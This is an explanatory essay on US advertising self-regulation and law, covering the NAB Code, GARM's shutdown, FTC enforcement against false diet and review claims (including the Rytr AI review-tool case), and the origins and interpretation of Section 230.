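Legal risk was probably the main reason the NAB dropped the whole Code. Greene had rejected the two defenses that almost any rule in it would have needed. A distiller or a fortune-teller whom the Code kept off the air could have cited his opinion, and private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases collect three times their losses. Greene also noted that a purely advisory standard, which nobody promises to follow, might be reasonable, so the NAB could have kept the truth-in-advertising rules as advice. But Mark Fowler now ran the FCC and wanted fewer rules for broadcasters, and stations had little reason to support a code as protection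 against regulation that was no longer coming.

Some of the standards outlasted the Code. The networks kept their own clearance departments, and the distillers' trade association kept its members' liquor ads off television until 1996. In 1990 Congress limited commercials in children's programs to twelve minutes an hour on weekdays and ten and a half on weekends. The Code's 1976 limits had been twelve minutes on weekdays and nine and a half on weekends.

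### The advertisers' version

The nearest online successor to the Code came from advertisers. The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019, a few months after a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast his attack on two mosques live on Facebook. Big brands did not want their ads next to such material, and each platform defined it differently. GARM wrote common definitions for about a dozen categories, including terrorism, hate speech, illegal drugs and piracy, later adding misinformation. For each category, it described a "floor" below which no content should carry advertising, and several levels of risk above it that a brand could accept or avoid. GARM had no equivalent of the NAB's seal or hearings.

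On August 6, 2024, Elon Musk's company X sued the federation and several of its members. X alleged that they had used GARM to organize a boycott and had withheld billions of dollars after Musk bought the platform, then called Twitter. Two days later the federation shut GARM down, saying it could not afford the fight (Webster, 2024, *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*).

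On March 26, 2026, Judge Jane Boyle in Dallas dismissed the suit because X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent. She wrote that the advertisers had not tried to control any market but had "merely decided that they would not buy from X" (quoted in MediaPost (2026), *Musk Taps Former U.S. Solicitor General To Represent X In 'Ad Boycott' Appeal*). In July, X and the federation settled, and the federation promised never to revive GARM or create anything similar (Sriram (2026), *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute*).

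X is still pursuing ten advertisers in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The Justice Department has sided with X, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). The American Antitrust Institute, which generally favors stricter enforcement, thinks Boyle should have asked whether the boycott reduced competition, because if it did, X's losses flowed from that. *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* takes no position on whether it did. Mars, CVS, Nestlé and others have asked the court to uphold the dismissal, and as of early November it had not ruled.

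The government has had more success, without a trial. In September 2025 the FTC approved the merger of two advertising agencies, Omnicom and Interpublic, on condition that the merged company not coordinate with others to steer ads away from publishers over their politics. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states filed a complaint against three more advertising agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, which settled immediately. The FTC accused them of agreeing on a common "brand safety" standard that cost disfavored publishers their advertising revenue. The orders last ten years. Later that year the FTC proposed an order against Havas, the last of the "Big Six" agencies to settle. The FTC described the same theory in each case.

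### Consumer protection or cartel?

Courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition, and good intentions do not excuse harm to it. Not every shared standard is suspect, though, and the two bodies' rules differ considerably in how much legal doubt they raise.

The Code's ban on fake testimonials cost stations some revenue and excluded only ads that the law already forbade. Nobody sued over it, and it is hard to see who could have. The multiple-product rule brought stations money and did almost nothing for viewers. Under the time limits, viewers saw fewer commercials and advertisers probably paid more for each one. No court decided whether those limits were legal. When Congress later limited commercial time in children's programs, the antitrust objection no longer applied, because stations were obeying a law instead of an agreement with their competitors.

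GARM is harder to classify. X's best argument is Greene's macaroni case, in which the court held that buyers had illegally agreed to buy less of something. Yun (2026) makes a related point from the engineers' decision in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, that when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a trading partner, the harm falls on that partner. The macaroni makers wanted cheaper wheat, but it is less clear what Mars or CVS gained by staying off X. Each also had its own reason to keep its ads away from hate speech, whatever the others did.

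The FTC's case concerns a different market, in which agencies compete to advise advertisers on where to place their ads. According to AdNews' *WPP, Publicis and dentsu agree to stop advertising ‘collusion’*, the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that a common standard deprived clients of a choice between different standards. This theory is coherent and closer to ordinary antitrust than X's, but no judge has tested the evidence for it because every agency settled. It is most persuasive on misinformation, where a shared definition lets competitors decide together which lawful publishers deserve money, whereas terrorism and piracy are mostly illegal already.

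On the evidence so far, "cartel" fits the broadcasters' multiple-product rule much better than it fits GARM. Yet the two efforts ended similarly. The NAB gave up rules that nobody had challenged, and GARM closed over a lawsuit that a judge later dismissed. Defending a standard can cost a trade association more than its members gain from having one, especially when the government is hostile. Fifty years after an FCC chairman pressed broadcasters to adopt a common standard in 1975, an FTC chairman was pressing advertising agencies to abandon one.

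A public agency can avoid the antitrust problem by writing the standard itself and leaving each company to apply it separately. The FTC did this with its list of impossible diet claims. A station that rejects the FatFoe ad because of the list has not made an agreement with its competitors.

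## False advertising: the FTC and the media that carried the ads

The FTC could order an advertiser to stop making a claim, but it had much less power over the station or newspaper that ran the ad. It therefore asked the media to voluntarily turn away ads that made any of the diet claims it had listed as impossible.

### What the FTC can do to an advertiser

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to stop unfair competition, and at first the agency could act against a false ad only if the ad took business from honest rivals. In 1931 the Supreme Court set aside an FTC order against the maker of Marmola, an "obesity cure" containing thyroid extract, because the agency had shown no harm to competitors, and harm to customers was not enough. In 1938 Congress also banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," so the FTC no longer had to show that a false ad hurt competitors. An ad is deceptive if it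 is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision.

In a 1972 decision about a Pfizer sunburn remedy, the FTC held that an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A claim made without evidence therefore breaks the law even if it later turns out to be true, and the FTC does not have to prove it false. Health claims need scientific evidence, usually clinical trials. In April 2026 the FTC accused TruHeight, which sold supplements that it said would make children taller, of resting its claims on a single study that the company had sponsored. The study had 32 participants and lasted six months, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *It's a Tall Tale*.

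Most cases end in a consent order, in which the advertiser agrees to stop. If the advertiser refuses, the FTC can bring the case before its own administrative judge, and the advertiser can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. An advertiser that violates a final order can owe up to $53,088 per violation, but a first deceptive ad normally brings no fine. In a speech to broadcasters, *Radio Advertising and the Federal Trade Commission* (Davis, 1934), the FTC's vice chairman called its procedures "not punitive, but injunctive."

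From the 1980s the FTC got around this limit. A section of its statute lets it ask a federal court for an injunction, and it persuaded judges to order refunds in the same cases. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender whom a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The justices held unanimously that the section does not authorize refunds. The House passed a bill that year to restore the power, but the Senate did not.

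The FTC can still recover money under another section, but it usually has to win an administrative order first and then prove in court that the seller was dishonest or fraudulent, and by then the money may be gone. When a seller has broken one of the FTC's specific trade rules, the agency can go directly to court for refunds, and for penalties if the seller knew or should have known about the rule. This gave the FTC a strong reason to write specific rules after 2021.

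### The industry's own referee

Advertisers also police one another. In 1971 the advertising industry set up the National Advertising Division (NAD), now part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs. Companies use it mostly to challenge competitors' ads, and it opens about a fifth of its cases itself. NAD asks the advertiser for its evidence, decides whether it supports the claim, and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone. If an advertiser refuses to take part or to follow the decision, NAD refers the case to the FTC or another agency and reports the ad to platforms and sometimes to other media.

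BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that NAD closed 143 matters during the year. In six, NAD found the challenged claims fully supported. In 86, the advertiser dropped or changed at least some of its claims or NAD recommended that it do so. NAD referred 12 matters, about 8 percent, to the government. Four of those referrals came from 24 follow-up reviews, in which NAD checks whether an advertiser has carried out an earlier decision.

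NAD referred an average of 12 cases a year to the FTC from 2013 to 2020 and five a year from 2021 to 2024, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025), which calls the low number a positive sign. It also notes that some advertisers return to NAD once the FTC contacts them, as two did in 2024. The threat of referral seems to work on companies that expect to stay in business. But these figures cover only ads that came to NAD's attention, usually because a competitor with a legal budget complained, and they do not show how many advertisers obey the law.

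### What the media risked

Before Congress wrote an exemption for the media, the FTC and the press had worked one out. Davis told the broadcasters that publishers and stations "almost invariably" avoided becoming defendants alongside the advertiser by promising in writing to follow any order or settlement in the case. In July 1934 the FTC also began asking networks and stations to send in their advertising scripts, and 593 of the 596 stations complied. By mid-September it had received nearly 180,000 scripts and examined about 146,000, setting aside one in seven for a closer look.

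In 1938, Congress passed a narrow exemption for outlets and agencies that name the advertiser on request. It protects them only from liability "under this section," meaning 15 U.S.C. 54 (*False advertisements; penalties*, 2022). That section makes false advertising a crime only for food, drugs, devices, services and cosmetics, and only if the product may injure people who use it as directed or in the usual way, or if the advertiser meant to defraud or mislead. The maximum penalty is a $5,000 fine and six months in prison, or $10,000 and a year for a repeat offense.

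The exemption therefore protects an outlet only from a minor criminal charge. On a plain reading, the outlet has to name only advertisers and agencies residing in the United States, so it can withhold a foreign seller's name without losing the exemption.

The FTC could still name an outlet in a civil complaint or ask a court to stop an ad from running. Congress evidently expected these injunctions to apply to newspapers, because a neighboring section requires courts to exempt any issue that an injunction would delay. In practice, the agency seldom pursued the media.

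Readers could sue, but they rarely won unless the outlet had vouched for the product or the danger was clear from the ad itself. In 1969 a California appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld an award of about $4.4 million against *Soldier of Fortune* magazine for a "gun for hire" ad that had led to a murder. Outlets that help write ads take on more risk, so *Operation Failed Resolution* (Felsten, Driscoll and colleagues, 2014) advised media companies to watch sponsored articles about weight loss closely.

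### The diet-ad experiment

The FTC had been suing sellers of weight-loss products for years, but in 2002 its staff reported that the ads were getting worse. That November the agency asked ten scientists to assess the claims it saw most often, and used their answers to draw up the list of seven. In February 2003 the chairman, Timothy Muris, went through the claims with cable advertising executives and asked them to "do the right thing." In December the agency published a guide for advertising staff. The FTC intended the guide to work by "simple facial review, rather than in-depth investigation," so that a salesperson needed only to read the ad.

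The FTC's *2004 Weight-Loss Advertising Survey* (2005) measured the result. A contractor monitored television, radio and about 635 print publications from February to May 2004 and collected 1,156 weight-loss ads. After it removed duplicates and ads for products that the list did not cover, such as diet shakes and prescription drugs, 293 remained. Two people read each ad independently and settled their disagreements, and FTC staff reviewed every ad that the readers had marked as making one of the seven claims. For comparison, the staff used the 98 ads from a 2001 survey that were for similar products in similar media.

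| Ads making an impossible claim | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the seven claims | 48 of 98 (49%) | 45 of 293 (15%) |
| Two pounds or more a week without diet or exercise | 42 of 98 (43%) | 16 of 293 (5%) |
| Any of the seven, in the same national magazines | 6 of 13 (46%) | 5 of 34 (15%) |

The trade publication Next TV rounded the starting figure up in *Media Trim Some False Claims*, reporting a fall from over 50 percent. It also joked that the study needed about as many disclaimers as some diet ads.

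The survey had no control group, which is its main weakness. The 2001 sample had also included 80 ads for the same kinds of product in direct mail, email and websites, where no outlet could have turned them away. The staff did not collect such ads again in 2004, so they could not check whether false claims fell only where outlets screened ads. The drop could therefore also reflect the FTC's lawsuits, publicity about the problem, or a federal ban on the diet ingredient ephedra, which took effect in the middle of the survey.

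FTC staff and a coalition of health groups collected the 2001 ads, while the contractor collected the 2004 ads, and neither sample was random. The staff also decided that 19 ads marked by the contractor's readers did not clearly make one of the seven claims. Without those changes, the 2004 figure would have been 22 percent. The percentage of magazine ads that were false fell mostly because the total number of magazine ads nearly tripled, while the number of false ones fell only from six to five.

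Even 22 percent is less than half of 49, and the biggest fall was in the claim that is easiest to spot, so the campaign probably had some effect. But the staff did not check whether advertisers had moved to the internet or reworded their claims, for example by leaving out the number of pounds. A reworded ad gets past the salesperson and may mislead customers just as much.

Later events suggest that this happened often. Sensa sold a powder to sprinkle on food, promising that buyers could "get a gym body without going to the gym." It advertised for six years in infomercials, magazines, newspaper inserts and radio spots, many of them in respected outlets, before agreeing in January 2014 to a $26.5 million settlement. Felsten and colleagues point out that weight loss of about two pounds a week does not necessarily look extreme. The FTC issued a new version of its guide on the day of the settlement.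 In an accompanying letter to outlets, dated 2013, the head of its consumer protection bureau wrote that bogus promises "still show up in reputable media outlets" (Rich, 2013). The FTC had persuaded outlets to screen ads but could not make them continue.

### An ad without a salesperson

The FTC had left websites and email out of its 2004 survey because no third party checked ads there before they ran. This was true of a seller's own website, so the agency warned customers directly. It put up a website for a fake diet pill called FatFoe and showed a message about diet fraud to anyone who tried to order.

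A search engine or social network is different, because it sells space for ads as a newspaper does and could read them first. But a salesperson no longer looks at each one. An advertiser can now write an ad, choose who will see it and pay by card without speaking to anyone. Large platforms such as Meta do review ads, mostly with software, and Section 230 protects them from most suits by customers if the review fails. The FTC's advice to the media assumes that someone in the company already gives each ad "the once-over" (FTC), which was a reasonable assumption at a newspaper.

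Many online advertisers are also beyond the reach of American regulators. In 2025 Vesync, which sells air purifiers under the Levoit brand, brought NAD cases against four companies from Shenzhen, China, that sold replacement filters. NAD referred two of the cases to the government and closed the other two administratively. It also referred a case about T-Mobile that year, but the FTC can easily find a company like T-Mobile. Newspapers needed a working address for their advertisers in order to get paid, whereas a marketplace seller can close one account and open another.

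### Endorsements by ordinary people

In 2004, almost half of the diet ads in the FTC's survey used testimonials, and in 55 of them a customer claimed to have lost at least 40 pounds. Many of the ads relied on small print such as "results not typical." In 2009 the FTC revised its Endorsement Guides, which explain how the ban on deception applies to testimonials, and said such disclaimers were no longer enough. An advertiser whose customer reports an unusual result must now clearly state what users can generally expect.

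The 2009 revision also applied the guides to bloggers, and the FTC updated them again in July 2023. Anyone with a connection to a brand that the audience would not expect, such as payment or a free product, has to disclose it clearly, and for a video the disclosure has to be in the video itself. The guides are the FTC's interpretation of the law and do not have the force of a rule, so the agency has to prove deception in each case and cannot seek a fine for breaking the guides alone.

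An influencer may write an ad, appear in it and publish it, jobs that used to belong to different companies, and nobody at an outlet sees the ad beforehand. The brand remains liable for what it pays people to say. In 2025 the National Advertising Division (NAD) pursued the comedian Kevin Hart, Fabletics and JPMorgan Chase over Hart's posts for the two companies. All three changed or dropped advertising or received a recommendation to do so.

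Compliance among smaller influencers looks poor. In a 2018 study, Princeton researchers Arunesh Mathur, Arvind Narayanan and Marshini Chetty searched about half a million YouTube videos and two million Pinterest posts for affiliate links, which pay the poster when someone buys through them. Only about one in ten of the videos and posts with such links included any disclosure. The study is old and covers only one kind of payment, but a comparable check of a television station would not have found such a high rate of undisclosed sponsorship.

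### The fake-review rule

In August 2024 the FTC turned part of this guidance into a binding rule, which took effect on October 21. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists its six prohibitions. A business may not write, buy or sell fake reviews, or pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. Its managers and staff may not review its products without disclosing who they are. It may not run a supposedly independent review site that it controls, suppress bad reviews and present the rest as the full set, or buy or sell fake followers and likes. The ban on fake reviews covers reviews by people who do not exist, including AI-generated reviews. A website that only hosts other people's reviews does not break this part of the rule.

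The FTC moved slowly at first. In December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name and gave them five business days to say how they would comply (KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026)). One practice in the letters was paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family.

TruHeight was the first public case. The FTC alleged that the company offered customers rewards for five-star reviews, had employees write others, and used fake profiles and AI-generated comments to praise the product on its own social media pages. According to the FTC, the case ended with a $4 million judgment, of which TruHeight and its two owners had to pay $750,000.

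In May 2026 the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly invented local repair businesses, gave them five-star reviews and passed customers' calls to outside technicians. More than 100,000 people reportedly paid it tens of millions of dollars (GALA's *FTC and State AGs Target Reviews and Deceptive Business Listings*). The rule was made for cases like this, because it lets the government seek civil penalties at once instead of waiting for the company to violate an order.

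Other settlements in 2026 combined several kinds of claims. Doxo, a bill-payment service, agreed to pay $2.1 million over hidden fees and ads that impersonated the companies its customers owed money to (Law360, *Doxo To Pay FTC $2.1M Over Misleading Ads And Fees*). In November the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million over complaints that included late shipping and suppressed bad reviews (Newsroom America). The agency can still recover large sums after *AMG*, at least from a company with assets and a reason to settle. The FTC did not sue the search engines or social networks that sold ad space to TruHeight and Doxo.

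### AI-written reviews and claims about AI

Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing tool, offered a feature that generated customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that these reviews contained specific details the user had never supplied, so anyone who posted one would almost certainly be posting something false. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them (FTC). Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the service.

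A year later, with two Republican commissioners left and none from the other party, the agency voted 2–0 to cancel the settlement. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognizes three situations in which a supplier answers for a customer's deception:

- The supplier provides the deceptive marketing material itself.
- The product has no honest use.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive.

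The commissioners found that Rytr fit none of them. Its tool could produce an honest first draft for a customer to edit, and the complaint had not identified any published fake review. When Andrew Ferguson, now chairman, voted against the original settlement, he argued that the complaint's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters, and the commissioners repeated that argument.

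The lack of a single published review was a serious gap in the case. The comparison with pencils is a weaker argument, because a pencil does not add details the writer never thought of. A tool that makes up facts about a product its user has described in a few words does some of what a dishonest copywriter used to do, and the order barely addresses this. The order also leaves open what would count as "reason to know." A company that can see one subscriber generating thousands of reviews knows a good deal, although the commissioners did not think it was enough here.

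Anyone who posts a fake review is still liable, whether or not a machine wrote it. The FTC has also kept enforcing the ordinary evidence rule against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. In January 2025 it finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer." That April it accused Workado of claiming 98 percent accuracy for its AI-text detector, which had been only 53 percent accurate in tests on general text. NAD took the same approach in its review of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, finding that a study in which users reported feeling more productive did not support the claim that they were.

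These cases involve a definite claim and an identifiable advertiser, so the old law fits them well. How much responsibility the makers of AI tools bear for their customers' ads now depends more on who sits on the commission. The FTC banned Rytr's review service in December 2024 and found it lawful a year later, under the same statute. Rytr's case was the first the FTC reopened under a White House plan calling for it to review orders that burden AI, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. In 2026 the Supreme Court held that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will.

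## The Communications Decency Act of 1996 and Section 230

Section 230, the law that stops most customers from suing a platform over a false ad, grew out of two libel suits from the 1990s. Congress passed it in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, which also tried to apply broadcasting's indecency rule to the internet. The Supreme Court struck down the online indecency rule in 1997, but Section 230 is still law.

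### Cubby and Stratton Oakmont

Before the web became popular, people went online through subscription services such as CompuServe and Prodigy. CompuServe offered its members thousands of publications and more than 150 discussion forums. An outside company ran its Journalism Forum and had a contract with the publisher of Rumorville, a daily newsletter about the broadcasting business. In April 1990 Rumorville allegedly called a new competitor, Skuttlebut, a "start-up scam" and said that WABC had "bounced" Robert Blanchard, one of the people behind Skuttlebut.

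Blanchard and his company sued CompuServe, and in *Cubby v. CompuServe Inc* (1991) a federal judge in New York, Peter Leisure, ruled against them without a trial. Rumorville's publisher loaded each issue straight into CompuServe's computers, where subscribers could read it at once, and CompuServe said it had never received a complaint. Leisure compared the service to a library or newsstand and gave it the bookseller's protection, making it liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the statements. CompuServe could refuse to carry a newsletter, but once it had accepted one it had little control over the contents. An early article from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) described the case as a possible model for other courts, although the ruling did not bind them.

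Prodigy marketed itself differently, as a family-oriented service, and one of its directors wrote newspaper articles comparing its control over messages to a newspaper's. Software scanned every message for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" enforced written guidelines and could delete messages that broke them. In October 1994 an unidentified person wrote on Prodigy's "Money Talk" board that Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage firm, was a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired," and that a stock offering it had handled was a criminal fraud.

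The firm sued for $200 million. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), New York trial judge Stuart Ain held that Prodigy was the publisher of the messages. He agreed with the CompuServe ruling and thought that courts should generally treat bulletin boards like bookstores. But Prodigy had made a "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control," and had to accept the resulting liability. Prodigy objected that nobody could read 60,000 messages a day. Ain answered that its software and Board Leaders were already censoring messages despite the volume.

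Ain contrasted Prodigy with local CBS stations that apple growers had sued over a *60 Minutes* report. The stations had a contractual right to cut the program, and on the West Coast they had three hours to do it. They had cut other network programs but not this one, and a court cleared them.

Together, the rulings gave online services a reason not to check anything, because a service that tried to keep order was liable for whatever it missed, while one that read nothing had a bookseller's protection. Ain expected some services to moderate anyway, because customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the risk, but nobody found out whether he was right. Stratton Oakmont dropped its suit that October and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's efforts to have the ruling overturned, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notice *Broker drops suit against Prodigy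 over anonymous statements* (1995). Ain had noted that a decency bill then before Congress might override his decision.

### A ban and a protection

That bill became the Communications Decency Act, part of a telecommunications law that President Clinton signed on February 8, 1996. Its indecency ban came from Senator James Exon of Nebraska. The ban made it a crime to knowingly send an "indecent" message to anyone under 18. It also banned displaying online, where minors could see it, anything that described "sexual or excretory activities or organs" in terms that were patently offensive by community standards. This wording came almost directly from the definition the FCC had applied to George Carlin's monologue in *Pacifica*. The maximum penalty was two years in prison. Defendants could avoid conviction by showing that they had taken effective steps in good faith to keep minors out, or had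 asked visitors for a credit card or proof of age.

In the House, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden preferred to rely on filtering software that parents could buy. The House adopted their amendment by 420 votes to 4. Its supporters meant it to replace Exon's ban, but the final law included both. Neither proposal had a hearing before Congress took it up, and Senator Patrick Leahy later complained that the Senate "went in willy-nilly."

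The Cox–Wyden amendment is now Section 230. Its key sentence provides that no online service or user "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider." A separate clause protects a service from liability for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith to restrict access to" material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable," even if the Constitution protects that material. Under these provisions, Prodigy could have deleted some messages without becoming liable for the rest, and the people whose messages it deleted could not have sued it successfully.

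Section 230 does not require a service to remove anything. Cox and Wyden expected companies to set their own standards once the law stopped penalizing them for trying. Most television stations had followed their industry's code because they feared FCC rules, and Exon's ban might have put similar pressure on online services if it had survived.

### Why the Court would not treat the internet like radio

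The American Civil Liberties Union and 19 other plaintiffs sued as soon as Clinton signed the law, and a special three-judge court in Philadelphia blocked the ban. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). Justice John Paul Stevens, who had also written the Court's opinion in *Pacifica*, wrote for seven justices.

The government argued that *Pacifica* settled the matter. Stevens replied that in *Pacifica* the FCC had decided when a station could air the monologue, whereas Congress had banned indecent material from reaching minors at any hour. He added that the FCC knew radio well and had imposed no punishment, while the new law carried prison sentences and did not rely on any expert agency's judgment.

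He then went through the reasons the Court had given for regulating broadcasters more strictly than other speakers. One was that government had always supervised broadcasting, which was not true of the internet. This is the weakest of his points, because no new medium has a history of regulation, and radio had very little in 1926.

Stevens also reasoned that the internet, unlike the broadcast spectrum, could "hardly be considered a 'scarce' expressive commodity." About 40 million people were using it, the government expected 200 million by 1999, and anyone with a phone line could become a "town crier." Of his reasons, this one has held up best, even though a few companies now run the most popular sites.

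The remaining reason was that broadcasts enter the home uninvited. The trial court had found that people rarely came across sexual material online by accident, since they had to take several deliberate steps to reach it and nearly all of it carried a warning. In 1989 the Court had relied on the same distinction to strike down a ban on indecent recorded telephone messages, which people heard only if they chose to call. Stevens's description fit the web of 1996 but fits much less well now that apps choose videos for their users and play them automatically.

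The ban would have failed even without the comparison to radio. The law did not define "indecent" or explain how it differed from "patently offensive." The government's expert admitted that using any of Carlin's seven words online could be a felony. Stevens thought that the law might also cover discussions of safe sex or prison rape, and that a parent who emailed birth control information to a 17-year-old at college could go to prison if people in the college town found it offensive. Because a website reaches the whole country, the most easily offended community would in effect set the standard for everyone.

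The act's defenses would have protected commercial pornography sites, which already asked for credit cards. They would not have helped a nonprofit that offered free AIDS information and could not afford to check cards, or people in a chat room, who could not tell how old the others were. Stevens pointed to parental software as a less restrictive alternative. The trial court had expected reasonably effective software to be widely available soon, but this was more a prediction than a finding about what parents actually used.

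Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, agreed with most of the result but saw the law as an attempt to create "adult zones" online, which she thought Congress could do with a better-drafted statute. Congress tried again in 1998 with a narrower law covering commercial websites, but courts never let it take effect. In 2025 the Court came closer to her view when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on sites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors.

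The justices cut the words "or indecent" from one provision and left the ban on obscenity. The plaintiffs had not challenged that ban or Section 230. The House had passed Section 230 as an alternative to the ban on indecency, though the final law contained both. Support is therefore hard to find in the record for the claim, sometimes made by people who want to repeal Section 230, that services received immunity in return for keeping the internet decent.

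### Kenneth Zeran's telephone

On April 25, 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted an ad on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for "Naughty Oklahoma T-Shirts" with slogans mocking the attack. The contact listed was "Ken," at the Seattle home number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the ad. He received angry calls and death threats, and he could not change the number because he ran his business from home.

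Zeran called AOL the same day. An employee promised to remove the ad but refused to post a retraction. Another ad appeared the next day, and more followed over the next four days, with bumper stickers and key chains now also for sale. Zeran kept calling AOL, and its staff told him they would soon close the account. By April 30 he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. On May 1 an announcer at KRXO, an Oklahoma City radio station, read the first ad on the air and urged listeners to call the number. The police watched Zeran's house for his safety. After a newspaper exposed the hoax and the station apologized, the calls fell to fifteen a day.

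Zeran did not sue whoever had posted the ads, saying that AOL had kept too few records to identify the person. His suit against the station failed in 2000, when an appeals court found no evidence that anyone thought less of him, since the callers knew him only as "Ken." The station, a licensed broadcaster that had repeated the hoax to a whole city, paid no damages either, although it did have to defend itself on the facts.

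In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, held that Section 230 barred Zeran's suit against AOL over ads posted on its service. The ads predated the law, but Zeran sued after it took effect. The court rejected his argument that even if AOL was not a publisher, it was liable as a distributor because it knew about the ads and left them up.

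Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson rejected the distinction between publishers and distributors. He reasoned that a person can commit libel only by publishing something, so a distributor is a kind of publisher whom the law treats more leniently. Once AOL received a complaint, it had to decide, as publishers do, whether to keep, edit or withdraw the ad.

He also predicted that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would have to investigate each one quickly and make a legal judgment, while anyone could complain about any message at no cost. Because a service would risk a lawsuit only by leaving a message up, it would have "a natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification," whether they were libelous or not. Services would also stop looking for bad material, because finding it would give them the knowledge that made them liable.

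### Did the court go beyond the text?

Zeran's lawyers argued from the wording of Section 230. Judges in the CompuServe and Prodigy cases had distinguished publishers from distributors, and Congress, writing soon afterward, had mentioned only publishers. Justice Clarence Thomas strengthened the argument in 2020 in a statement on *Malwarebytes*, a case the Supreme Court had declined to hear. He pointed out that the same 1996 law made it a crime to knowingly display indecent material to minors, so on Wilkinson's reading Congress had created liability for knowing distribution in one section and abolished it in another without saying so. He also noted that in the clause on good-faith removal, where Congress plainly wanted full immunity, it wrote that no provider "shall be held liable."

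Others object to the purpose Wilkinson found in the law. The commentary in FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* says he read a broad aim of promoting free speech into a provision meant to encourage screening. *Rebooting Cybertort Law* (Rustad and Koenig, 2005) argues that courts stretched a narrow protection for publishers into immunity from all tort suits, and proposes that services should have to remove unlawful material once they have actual notice of it. This would have been easy in Zeran's case, because AOL knew which ads he meant and its staff had already agreed that they should come down.

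Defenders of *Zeran* can point to Section 230's policy statement in favor of keeping the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation," which supports Wilkinson's account of the law's purpose. A 2002 House committee report listed *Zeran* among the decisions that had read the law correctly, and Congress has amended Section 230 without overturning the decision. The California Supreme Court followed *Zeran* in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), a suit against a woman who had reposted someone else's article attacking a doctor. The court found it troubling to protect people who deliberately repeat libels, but thought that only Congress could change the rule.

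The critics have the better argument about the wording. The defenders' best argument is about consequences and does not depend on what Congress meant in 1996. AOL could easily have handled Zeran's complaint, but a rule making it liable after notice would also have covered every other complaint, including those from people trying to silence accurate criticism. Limiting the duty to large companies with legal departments would help, but some companies would try to stay just under the limit, and some very large online communities consist mostly of volunteers.

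### Copyright and the takedown notice

Copyright offers a comparison for Wilkinson's prediction, because Section 230 does not apply to intellectual property. In 1998 Congress gave services that host users' material conditional immunity from copyright claims. A service keeps this immunity if it names an agent to receive complaints, cuts off repeat infringers and promptly removes material after a valid notice.

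A takedown notice must identify the copyrighted work and the infringing copy, and the sender must declare under penalty of perjury that they represent the owner. The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, and the service then restores the material after ten to fourteen business days unless the owner sues. Owners who knowingly misrepresent a claim can be liable for damages. A service that ignores the system can owe up to $150,000 in damages for each work if a court finds willful infringement.

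This produced enforcement on a scale that no broadcast regulator ever attempted. By late 2024, copyright owners had asked Google to remove more than ten billion links from its search results. YouTube went further than the law requires with Content ID, which it introduced in 2007, the year Viacom sued it for a billion dollars. The system compares each upload with files that copyright owners have supplied and lets them block a match or take its advertising revenue. The threat of damages had brought back the clearance used in broadcasting, with software doing the checking.

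Platforms also took down lawful material. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield studied a sample from more than 100 million takedown requests and reported in 2016 that about 4 percent were fundamentally flawed because the targeted material did not match the work in the notice. Another 28 percent or so raised clear questions about validity, for example because the use might have been lawful. Posters seldom sent counter-notices. In the first half of 2021, YouTube users disputed fewer than 1 percent of Content ID claims but won about 60 percent of those disputes. Nobody knows how many of the undisputed claims were wrong.

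Wilkinson was therefore right that services would remove material before investigating complaints, but his fear that they would stop screening did not come true in copyright. Copyright is an unusually easy case, however, because software can tell whether two recordings match, and studios have both the money and the motive to send notices. Software cannot identify a false accusation in the same way because there is no reference file to compare it with.

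### The sex-trafficking exception

Congress added an exception to Section 230 in 2018. Backpage, a classified ad site, had become the largest market for commercial sex in the United States, and in 2016 an appeals court had rejected a suit by three young women who said traffickers had sold them through its ads when they were minors. The new law, known as FOSTA, allowed some suits by trafficking victims and some state prosecutions that Section 230 had blocked. The law also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with up to 25 years in prison for aggravated cases.

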